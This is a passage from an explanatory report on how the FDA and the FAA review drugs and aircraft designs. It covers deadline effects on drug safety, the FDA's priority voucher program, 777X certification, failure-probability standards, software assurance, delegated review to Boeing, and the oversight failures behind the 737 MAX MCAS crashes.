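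In the same study, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events (a ratio of 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.87), probably because reviewers finish early when the evidence is clear. If so, a short review is not a bad sign in itself, and problems arise when a difficult review runs out of time. Accelerated approval had a rate ratio of 2.20, but it differs from a fast review. As *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* explains, this route lets companies rely on surrogate markers (such as a shrinking tumor) in their main trials, so the evidence itself is thinner.

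Cohen, Gurun and Li found a similar pattern where there was no formal deadline, in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021). Around the world, drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. About 20% of approvals come in the December surges, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), whereas an even spread would put about 8% in the whole month. Drugs approved in these surges have more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths, and the link is strongest for those that regulators rushed most. This pattern is harder to explain by differences in how difficult the drugs were to review, because that difficulty has no obvious connection with the calendar. Regulators might still choose to clear certain kinds of drugs before a holiday.

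All of these studies measure the quality of review by what happens after approval, which is an imperfect test. A black-box warning may concern a side effect too rare to appear in any trial, in which case the reviewers missed nothing. But such side effects should not be more common among drugs approved just before deadlines unless the kinds of drugs or the quality of review differ. Hurrying at the end of a review probably does some harm, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence from patent examiners is cleaner, because Frakes and Wasserman could follow the same people as their time per application shrank.

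The harm also does not show that deadlines were a mistake. Patients benefited when shorter reviews got them a good drug a year earlier, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits of speed could outweigh the extra safety problems.

### The priority voucher

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much larger cut in review time. Under the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which Marty Makary created, selected drugs would get a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. A drug qualified if it served at least one of five aims, such as responding to a public health crisis, moving production to the United States or making medicine more affordable. The legal standard for approval stayed the same.

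To speed up review, companies submitted parts of the application as they finished them (a "rolling" review) and had more contact with the FDA beforehand. According to McGovern (2026), *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, a review team wrote its own recommendation, and a council then discussed it with senior FDA leaders, much as specialists on a hospital "tumor board" discuss one patient's cancer. The FDA center responsible for the drug still made the final decision.

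This was ambitious, because a review usually takes 7,849 hours of staff time, equivalent to about 4.5 people working on nothing else for ten months. Doing the same work in two months would take about 23 people, and in one month about 45. By the FDA's own method of costing faster reviews, a two-month review would cost about $14 million. Rolling submission helps, because some of the work can start before the review period begins. But adding people cannot speed up every step. A team leader has to wait for the specialists' reviews before combining them, and the company needs time to answer questions.

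Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the program almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS's *DIA* reported. Presumably he meant that it implies reviewers could have finished in two months all along.

The FDA gave vouchers to 22 drugs and had approved 12 of them by November 2026. The approvals included a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy and the first gene therapy for a genetic form of hearing loss. The program saved eight months or more for several drugs, according to McGovern. Cutting eight months from a ten-to-twelve-month review leaves two to four months, so at least some of these approvals came close to the target.

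Most public criticism concerned the choice of drugs and political influence. Critics suspected that the program favored companies that had met President Trump's demands, for instance by offering lower prices. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the council consisted of political appointees. Peter Lurie, a former FDA executive, said that the agency had ceded decisions to these appointees, put consumers at risk by compressing reviews, and explained too little in public. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the program "the worst of both worlds". She thought it risked serious political interference for little benefit, since many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast routes.

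The program's defenders can point out that career reviewers still wrote the recommendations and the relevant center still made the final decision, but this only partly answers Lurie. Reviewers know that their recommendation will go before appointees who picked the drug as a national priority, which makes it harder to recommend against approval. An outsider cannot tell whether anyone softened a recommendation for this reason.

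Some of the drugs chosen also made the speed riskier. After an April 2026 executive order on treatments for serious mental illness, the FDA gave vouchers to three companies developing psychedelics or related drugs for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. It has not approved any of the three drugs. Psychiatric drugs probably deserve an unhurried review more than any other class, because in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* they had almost four times the comparison group's rate of later safety events.

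On November 12, 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the voucher program. The agency had awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and the council had stopped working. One source said that FDA leaders had told companies they could still apply, but that the applications would not advance. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported the same day that the program had been shelved and that the agency also appeared to have stopped disclosing the letters that explain its refusals. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, denies that the program is over and says it is refining the program using feedback from a June hearing. Career scientists are again setting the timelines for the nine drugs still in the program.

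A program that depends this much on one commissioner could change under the next one. In November the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, which analysts did not expect to disrupt the agency (Gardner 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). At the end of the month the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named as acting commissioner Sara Brenner, a White House policy aide who once worked in the FDA's medical device division. Some analysts now expect no full-time chief for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). An acting commissioner from the White House may find it harder to refuse its requests than a Senate-confirmed one would. For an individual drug, though, it probably matters more that career scientists control the timeline again.

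Nobody can yet say whether the voucher reviews were worse than ordinary ones. Among the drugs in the *JAMA* study, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, and even the oldest voucher approvals are much more recent than that. Even after a decade, 12 drugs will be too few to show much either way. At the usual rate, about four of them will have had a safety event by then, and six could easily be due to chance.

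### Fewer people, same deadlines

The FDA lost staff in 2025 through layoffs and early retirement offers. It still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). Drug companies were having more trouble dealing with the agency, and Nathan Downing, a lawyer at a firm that advises on FDA matters, did not expect the shortage to end soon.

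The official record on deadlines looks much better. For submissions received in fiscal year 2024, the FDA met all ten of its goals for reviewing applications on time, even though it finished many of those reviews in 2025, when staff were leaving. For fiscal year 2025 submissions, it was meeting eight of the ten goals at the end of the year and could no longer meet the other two. It reported that it reviewed all applications for new active ingredients and biologics on time, both priority and standard.

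The perfect score for standard applications means very little. The FDA has a year to decide them, so almost none of those received in fiscal year 2025 had reached their target dates by the end of that year. The 100% covers only applications the FDA had already decided, nearly all of them early, so it could not yet include late decisions. The figure for priority drugs is more informative because those received in the first four months of the year had reached their eight-month target dates by its end.

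The FDA met 25 of its 32 goals for meetings and replies to companies for fiscal year 2024 and was meeting 24 of 31 for 2025. The missed goals fit the companies' complaints, but they do not show that staff losses caused the problem, because the record for 2024 was about as weak.

Meeting a deadline shows that the agency still had enough staff to reach a decision, and it lets companies plan around the date. Chronic lateness would be a clear warning that the agency was overloaded. But a deadline record doesn't measure the share of problems that reviewers catch, because a reviewer who re-runs every analysis and one who skims the company's summary can both finish on time.

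A short-staffed FDA can still protect the public by deciding late or refusing the drug, but a late decision counts as a failure under the goals, and companies complain about refusals. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see a missed deadline at once, and that the punishment is quick and certain. A poor decision may not be discovered for years, if ever. Managers who have lost staff therefore have good reason to put meeting deadlines first.

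An agency that loses staff can keep meeting its deadlines by taking people off work that has none. Suppose an office of 100 people has 70 working on tasks with deadlines and 30 on everything else. If ten people leave and the managers keep the deadline work fully staffed, the other work loses a third of its people and the deadline record does not change. According to the FDA's report, the agency's goals leave out significant parts of its workload, including the review of applications to begin human trials and the monitoring of drugs already on the market. That monitoring is how the agency finds out that it approved an unsafe drug. If the staff losses have weakened it, the FDA will be slower to discover its false clearances, and for a while its approvals will look safer than they are.

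## How the FAA certifies an aircraft design

Airlines in the United States cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has found that its design meets the airworthiness rules. The agency records this finding in a type certificate, which covers every aircraft the manufacturer builds to that design. The FAA has no equivalent of the FDA's ten-month target. A review lasts until the applicant has shown compliance with every rule that applies.

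Certifying the Boeing 777X has taken far longer than planned. The 777X is an enlarged version of the 777, which the FAA first certified in 1995, with new engines and a wing so long that its tips fold up to fit airport gates. Boeing launched the program in 2013 and hoped to have the aircraft in service by 2020. The first model, the 777-9, first flew in January 2020 and has 541 firm orders, according to Air Data News' *Boeing 777-9 certification slips into 2027, FAA chief suggests*. It still had no certificate at the end of November 2026.

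### Agreeing on the rules

A manufacturer begins by applying to the FAA. The design generally has to meet the rules in force on the date of the application, so that the rules don't change while engineers are halfway through the work. An application for a large airliner lasts five years, and a company that takes longer has to meet a more recent set of rules.

Boeing applied to add the 777-9 to the existing 777 certificate, so the FAA will issue an amended certificate if it approves the design. An amended design must meet current rules where it changes significantly, but the manufacturer can often keep older rules for parts it doesn't change. Keeping the older rules is reasonable for a system that has flown safely for 30 years, but it also gives companies a reason to modify an old design when a new one might be safer. The 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, was also an amended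 design.

Some design features fit no existing rule. The FAA and the applicant work through these in issue papers, documents that set out the question, each side's position and eventually an agreed answer. If a feature is so unusual that the rules do not protect against its dangers, the FAA writes "special conditions" for that design and invites public comment on them. It did this in 2018 for the 777X's folding wingtips, because the existing rules were written for airliners whose wings keep their shape. Among other things, Boeing has to make sure that the crew gets multiple warnings before it can take off with the tips folded, and that the folded tips can withstand strong gusts on the ground.

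Like the FDA's meetings before a pivotal trial, issue papers settle what evidence will count before the company pays to produce it. But Broderick and Flottau warn in *Boeing 777-9 Launch Customers Brace For More Delays* that drawn-out arguments over design details could make a largely effective process unpredictable.

### From the plan to official flight tests

The applicant then writes certification plans. These list each rule, how the applicant will show that the design complies with it, and whether the FAA or someone acting for it will judge compliance. An engineer can check compliance with some rules by looking at a drawing. Others require calculations, laboratory tests, ground tests of the whole aircraft, or flight tests.

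Engineers use analysis and testing together to show, for example, that an aircraft's structure is strong enough. They calculate the greatest load the aircraft should ever meet in service, then show that the structure can bear 1.5 times as much. In September 2019 a 777X test airframe tore open at about 99% of that higher load. The *Seattle Times* reported that Boeing did not expect to repeat the test, because engineers could address such a small shortfall through analysis. That is defensible, because the test had shown that their calculations were very nearly right.

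Metal fatigue takes longer to test, so machines bend and pressurize another airframe to simulate years of flights. The FAA can certify a design before this test ends, but until it does, no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has simulated. The 777-9's test airframe had passed one full simulated service lifetime by July 2026, according to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026).

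Boeing also flies its own tests, but most of the flying that counts toward the certificate needs a Type Inspection Authorization (TIA) from the FAA. By granting one, the agency accepts that the design is mature enough for official testing and that the test aircraft matches the drawings. It has released the 777-9's tests in blocks:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | First flight |
| May 2021 | FAA tells Boeing that the aircraft is not ready for official tests |
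| July 2024 | FAA authorizes the first block |
| Early 2025 | Second block |
| November 2025 | Third block, the largest |
| June 2026 | Block 4B, covering avionics, stability and control |
| Late October 2026 | Final authorization still outstanding |

The 2021 refusal followed an incident in December 2020 in which a test aircraft pitched without any command from the pilots. Flymag's *Boeing 777-9X* also reports that the test fleet was grounded in August 2024 after failures were found in the links that carry engine thrust to the airframe. Boeing had expected permission for the third block by September 2025, but the company and the FAA were still working through the supporting analysis, according to Aviation News Online's *Boeing narrows third quarter losses, 777X delays impact earnings* (2025). The approval came in November, according to The Sun Daily's *Boeing begins critical 777X certification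 phase as delays continue* (2025).

By July 2026 the 777-9 fleet had flown more than 4,800 hours on about 1,700 flights, and Boeing had finished half the planned certification testing. The smaller 737-10 needed about 2,060 flight hours and the 737-7 only 686, because both differ much less from aircraft already in service.

The engine has its own certificate. GE Aviation's *GE9X Engine Achieves FAA Certification* (2020) describes a campaign with nine test engines. In early 2026 GE disclosed that a seal inside the engine might be wearing out too soon, and testing confirmed it. GE has redesigned the seal and needs FAA approval for the new part, although Boeing can keep using the old one for its tests, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* (2026). By then the engine had been certified for more than five years but had not carried any paying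 passengers, so the long delay to the aircraft gave GE time to find the fault.

The last tests include at least 300 hours of flying in conditions similar to airline service, the minimum for an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine. Boeing generally runs them alongside trials for ETOPS, the approval that lets a twin-engine aircraft fly more than 60 minutes from the nearest suitable airport. Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing* (2026) describes Boeing's 2003 tests of an earlier 777. Two aircraft made 38 flights totaling 267 hours, and on eight of those flights the crew shut down an engine for a long period, once for 6 hours and 29 minutes. Engineers learn far more from such flights than from 267 hours of ordinary flying, because the crew deliberately creates the dangerous situation.

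On October 27, 2026, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that the FAA had not yet allowed Boeing to complete the 777X's certification flight tests, the Chinese finance site 东方财富网 (2026) reported. Boeing still expected to deliver the first aircraft in 2027, according to Airways Magazine's *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash* (2026). A month later, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* (2026) reported that certification was heading for another delay.

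Boeing has taken more than $15 billion in charges on the delayed program, including $4.9 billion in a single quarter of 2025. Ortberg complained that September that certification was "way too slow". Broderick and Flottau's *Boeing's Latest 777-9 Delay Catches Customers Off Guard* called the remarks his first real public attack on the FAA. An outsider cannot easily tell how much of the extra time made the aircraft safer, but the FAA's willingness to keep a very large applicant waiting is a reason to take its eventual finding seriously.

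### Factories and aircraft in service

A type certificate approves a design. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate to build the aircraft in quantity, and the FAA examines its factories, suppliers and quality controls before issuing one. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

These later approvals give the FAA power over a company that already has its type certificate. The agency certified the 737 MAX 7 in the third quarter of 2026 and the MAX 10 in October (BNN Bloomberg, *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results*, 2026). As of November, Boeing had opened another 737 assembly line but still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

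The review also continues after delivery. Manufacturers must report certain serious failures to the FAA within 24 hours of confirming them. If a fault is likely to affect other aircraft of the same type, the agency can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft or change how crews operate it. In 2023, six years after the 737 MAX entered service, the FAA told 737 MAX pilots to limit their use of the engine anti-ice system in dry air, because Boeing had discovered that the system could overheat and damage the engine housing. Boeing has since redesigned the system and will fit the new version to both new aircraft and those already in service. The original certificate was a false clearance in this respect, and the FAA could correct it before the fault hurt anyone.

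### One in a billion

The rule that does most to shape an airliner's systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. It ties the permitted frequency of a failure to the harm it would do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply, and it puts numbers on the rule's verbal terms:

| Effect of the failure | Legal term | Average chance per flight hour |
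|---|---|---|
| Major: much smaller safety margins or a much heavier workload for the crew | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to being overwhelmed | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

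The last figure comes from rough historical arithmetic. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the total equally among them, so each could occur at most once per billion hours. The 100 was arbitrary. If a modern airliner had 1,000 such failures, each at the limit, its total risk would be ten times what regulators intended.

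The standard for a single failure is very strict. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year for 25 years, would accumulate 100 million flight hours. A failure that happens on average once in a billion flight hours would have about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in that time.

Engineers estimate such small probabilities with a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose that an aircraft would crash if it lost electronic control of its elevators, and that two separate channels, A and B, can each provide that control. A channel fails if its computer fails (15 times in a million hours) or its power supply fails (5 times in a million hours). Either fault is enough, so the engineer adds the rates and gets 20 in a million for each channel. The aircraft loses control only if both channels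 fail. On a one-hour flight that begins with both working, the engineer multiplies:

0.00002 × 0.00002 = 0.0000000004, or 0.4 in a billion

That meets the standard, but only if the two failures are independent and the crew knows about any fault before takeoff. The result changes dramatically without those assumptions:

| Assumption | Loss of both channels, per billion flight hours |
|---|---|
| Channels are independent and both work at takeoff | 0.4 |
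| One in 1,000 channel failures has a cause that disables both | About 20 |
| B can be broken without anyone noticing until a check every 1,000 hours | About 200 |
| Both channels share one power supply | About 5,000 |

In the third case, B will on average have been broken for 500 hours by the time someone finds the fault. So B has about a 1% chance of being broken at any given moment (500 × 0.00002), and A fails 20 times in a million hours. To get back below one in a billion, mechanics or an automatic self-test would have to check B about every five hours.

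A rule that the FAA published in the Federal Register (2024) covers the last two cases. Under the rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so an applicant cannot defend the shared power supply by claiming that it almost never breaks. The rule also requires that, where one hidden and one visible failure could together destroy the aircraft, the chance that the hidden one is present must generally be no more than 1 in 1,000.

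### Why test flights cannot prove it

The 3/n limit on unseen side effects in drug trials also applies to flight hours, so n hours without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the hourly failure rate. Showing with that confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion per hour would take about three billion hours without a failure. Boeing's four 777-9 test aircraft, flying day and night, would need about 86,000 years to log that many hours.

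The 777-9 flew 4,800 test hours without a catastrophic failure, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1 in 1,600 hours. That is more than 600,000 times the permitted rate for any one catastrophic failure. An airline fleet flying four million hours a year would take 750 years to fly the three billion hours needed. The bound also applies only to the tested design, so if engineers change the design after a failure, strictly speaking they have to start counting again.

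Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two software reliability researchers, put the problem another way in 1993. Suppose an engineer knows nothing about the failure rate, treats every value as equally likely, and then sees n hours without a failure. The chance of getting through another t hours is n/(n + t), so after 4,800 hours without a failure, the chance of another 4,800 is only 50%. Engineers have plenty of reasons to trust an airliner more than that, but those reasons have to come from evidence other than the number of test hours.

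Much of the evidence for hardware comes from breaking the problem into measurable parts. An engineer needs only about 150,000 failure-free hours to show that a channel fails no more than 20 times in a million hours, and similar parts may already have far more hours on other aircraft. The FAA uses service history in the same way for ETOPS. For some of the longest routes, it looks for no more than one in-flight shutdown per 100,000 engine hours across the worldwide fleet of an engine type, which can be shown quite quickly with a large fleet.

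Multiplying the failure rates is justified only if the parts fail independently, so engineers spend much of their effort looking for shared causes. They work through what would happen if each component failed, and check each area of the aircraft for things that could destroy several systems at once, such as a burst tire, a fire or fragments from an engine. They may then route cables along opposite sides of the fuselage, or use computers with different processors. But the analysis can include only causes that somebody thought of, so the final figure is more a test of whether the design has enough layers of protection against known dangers than an estimate of the true crash risk.

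### Software

Software is harder to deal with because it does not wear out. Its mistakes are there from the start and cause a failure when the wrong combination of inputs arrives. Two identical copies will fail together, so adding a second computer that runs the same program does not help.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The paper argues that statisticians can treat software failures like hardware failures, because inputs arrive unpredictably and make the failures look random from outside. Confirming a very low failure rate then takes the same impossible number of test hours as it does for hardware. The paper also considers models that predict reliability from how quickly programmers find and fix bugs. These have the same problem, because at very low failure rates the waits between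 bugs become impossibly long.

Engineers could instead have separate teams write different programs for the same task, but they could multiply the programs' failure rates, as in the fault tree, only if the programs failed independently. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers cannot simply assume independence, and that measuring how often two versions fail together would take as many hours as testing the whole system.

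This argument applies to anyone who judges the program only by running it. People who can read the code know more, and may be able to prove mathematically that it follows its specification. Someone who is already 99% sure that a program has no fatal mistakes needs far fewer hours of testing to be reassured. But most of the reassurance then comes from that prior confidence, which has to be based on judgments about how people wrote and checked the program.

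Regulators judge software by how carefully the company developed it and do not ask for a failure probability. Under DO-178C, the industry standard that the FAA recognizes, the number of objectives software must meet ranges from none, if it has no effect on safety, to 71, if its failure could be catastrophic. Developers have to trace every requirement through to code and tests, and people who did not do the work must check much of it. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a warning depends on three conditions, four well-chosen tests of the eight possible combinations may be enough.

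FAA reviewers examine this work in stages. Development assurance reviews cover this kind of evidence. In July 2026 the 737-10 had finished 98% of its flight tests but only 60% of the last of these reviews. Mike Sinnett, a senior Boeing executive, has described their broader use as a lesson from earlier programs.

No experiment has shown that software meeting the 71 objectives fails less than once in a billion hours. The best evidence is that airliners have relied on critical software for decades, and coding mistakes have caused very few fatal accidents, if any. But better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control have also made flying safer, and careful development does not prevent failures when a program correctly implements a mistaken specification.

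### Who does the work

The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service has employed roughly 1,300 to 1,500 people in recent years, including engineers, inspectors and test pilots. Besides certifying new designs, they oversee factories, monitor aircraft already flying and review foreign designs. The FAA said its staff spent about 200,000 hours over eight years on the Boeing 787. That is about 96 person-years, at least eight times the estimate for a new drug, but it averages only 12 full-time staff.

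Twelve people cannot check a whole airliner, so the FAA delegates certification findings to private people and companies. Federal law allows this, and the practice is older than the FAA itself. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that these delegates did more than 90% of the FAA's certification work.

Large manufacturers check parts of their own designs under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company sets up a unit of its employees to review drawings, approve test plans, witness tests and decide whether parts of the design comply with the rules. In that role they act for the FAA and must apply its standards, but the company pays their salaries and controls their careers. Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members and is not much smaller than the FAA's entire Aircraft Certification Service.

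The FAA charges American manufacturers nothing for a type certificate, so taxpayers fund its staff, but the applicant employs the people who make most of the findings. Drug companies, by contrast, pay fees that cover most of the cost of the FDA's program, but government employees review their applications.

The FAA keeps the decisions that set the terms of the review. It agrees on the rules, writes special conditions, grants exemptions, issues the type certificate and orders changes to aircraft in service. It also approves the procedures that an ODA follows and can have its own staff make any finding, as it should for new or especially dangerous features. It can also take back authority it has delegated. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022, and had its own inspectors issue them instead. It restored Boeing's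 authority in July 2026 after an eight-month safety review, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026).

There is a good case for delegation. A new airliner requires thousands of findings, many as routine as whether a bracket is strong enough. The people who best understand a new wing are usually those designing it, and an experienced colleague at the same company can spot a mistake while it is still cheap to fix. The government would struggle to hire such specialists, or to keep them busy between projects. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency's practice, but even half that number would mean several times the present staff. European regulators also rely heavily on manufacturers' engineers, and flying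 became much safer during the decades when delegation grew.

Manufacturers also have their own strong reasons to avoid crashes, which can cost them billions of dollars and damage their reputation. But a crash is uncertain and perhaps years away, whereas a late certificate costs money every month. A manager who is behind schedule will feel the cost of delay more, and may have influence over the employee making the finding.

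How much this matters depends on how well the FAA chooses which findings to check itself. Suppose company employees make 900 of a project's 1,000 findings, one of those 900 is dangerously wrong, and FAA engineers recheck 90 of them at random. The engineers have a 10% chance of checking the bad one. They can do much better by concentrating on the riskiest systems, but they need to know which those are, and they learn much of what they know about a new design from the applicant.

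## What delegated review missed on the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, after a review of almost five years. On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed another 157. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. Several Boeing employees, including some who were acting for the FAA, had known enough about MCAS to be worried by it. The FAA's own engineers did not fully understand it until after the first crash.

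### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward. When the wings meet the air at a steep angle (a high "angle of attack"), the engines tend to push the nose up, so the design risked breaking the FAA's handling rules. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

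The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. In an investigation published in 2020, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted more than 20 activations on the Lion Air flight and four on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

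Pilots could disable MCAS for the rest of a flight by cutting the power to the stabilizer's motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to do that. They landed safely, but the captain did not write down that they had cut the power, so the next crew did not know. The Ethiopian pilots also cut the power. They then had to move the stabilizer back with a hand wheel, which becomes very stiff at high speed, and they could not turn it.

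### The late change

Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if the aircraft was also experiencing strong g-forces. Flight tests then showed poor handling near a stall at low speed, where the stabilizer must move further to have the same effect. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at a time and no longer needed the g-force signal. One of them, the program's chief engineer, later told the House committee that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

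Boeing rated a false activation as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in extreme maneuvers. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out reliance on a single sensor. Boeing met the limit for a hazardous failure, one in 10 million flight hours, by assuming only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in an extreme maneuver at the time:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

A fault that occurred once in 10,000 hours could therefore pass. After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, with its own staff and experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) objected to using the 1 in 1,000 figure in a safety calculation, because the figure came from guidance on choosing test flights. In any case, both crews were making an ordinary climb when MCAS activated. If a false activation can be catastrophic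 in ordinary flight, a rate of one fault in 10,000 hours is 100,000 times too high.

The ratings also assumed that pilots would respond quickly. FAA guidance for test pilots often allowed one second to notice a malfunction and three more to react, and Boeing used the four-second total in its design. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily handle. After ten seconds, MCAS would have moved it the full 2.5 degrees.

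A ten-second response time was realistic. In a Boeing simulator in November 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and described the result as "catastrophic". The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not find any study supporting the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, but it found a 2013 NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they were expecting the problem.

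### What the FAA knew

Boeing did not hide MCAS from the FAA completely, but the people who needed the details did not get them:

| Date | Event | Who knew at the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond in the simulator | Nobody, as far as the House committee could find |
| June 2013 | Boeing staff plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and training | No evidence that anyone did, although a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan |
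| March 2016 | Boeing makes MCAS more powerful and, within hours, asks to remove it from the pilots' manual | The officials who approved the removal did not know about the change |
| June 2016 | A Boeing employee acting for the FAA raises concerns about faulty sensor readings | The employee did not pass the concerns on |
| Summer 2016 | FAA pilots fly test flights | The pilots knew about the more powerful MCAS |
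| January 2019 | FAA holds detailed meetings with Boeing after the first crash | Certification engineers begin to understand MCAS |

A 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, as reported by Courthouse News, confirms that the FAA's flight-test staff had heard about the change but the engineers responsible for certification had not. Boeing also failed to submit certification documents describing the increase in MCAS's power, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

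The safety assessment was out of date too. It covered revision C of the software requirements, which included only the high-speed version of MCAS. Boeing added the low-speed version in revision D and certified the aircraft with revision E, but did not update the assessment because it considered high speed the more dangerous case. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, at about the time official flight tests were due to start, too late to influence the design. The assumptions about pilots stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

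The rules for amended designs made this easier to miss, because they required Boeing to examine only what it had changed and what those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensor was the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect it, so it fell outside the review even though MCAS relied on its readings. A sensor fault that had once caused false warnings could now also make MCAS push the nose down.

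Boeing had analyzed what would happen if several things failed together. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst case, in which one stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing already rated that case as catastrophic, so it saw no need to revise the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis did not cover a single false reading by itself, which is what happened on both flights that crashed. European regulators had recommended that Boeing submit the analysis for certification, but the company kept it internal.

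The FAA had little reason to worry about MCAS, so it concentrated on the larger engines and the modified landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated the final approval to Boeing, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported.

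### Staff and pressure

The FAA initially let Boeing's delegated unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, and delegated more as the project went on. Boeing employees were therefore approving the method of proof as well as judging the results. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not think this was common practice at other companies.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for every 62 people in the unit. An engineer who spent half the working year checking the unit's work would have had about 17 hours for each person. The engineers also had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated, on five families of aircraft. Only two technical staff were assigned to each family, and some were new to the job.

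There is good evidence that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a complaint may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. But the inspector general also documented cases in which managers pushed for a quick finding without leaving enough time for a review, according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021).

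An FAA requirement for simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737 could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA imposed that requirement, and Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more. HSToday reported that Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on its delegated staff, an amount close to the discount on one aircraft.

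### Would more reviewers have caught it?

The obvious explanation for what the review missed is that the FAA had too few people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that staff shortages may have kept FAA specialists out of the project, and that the FAA's involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

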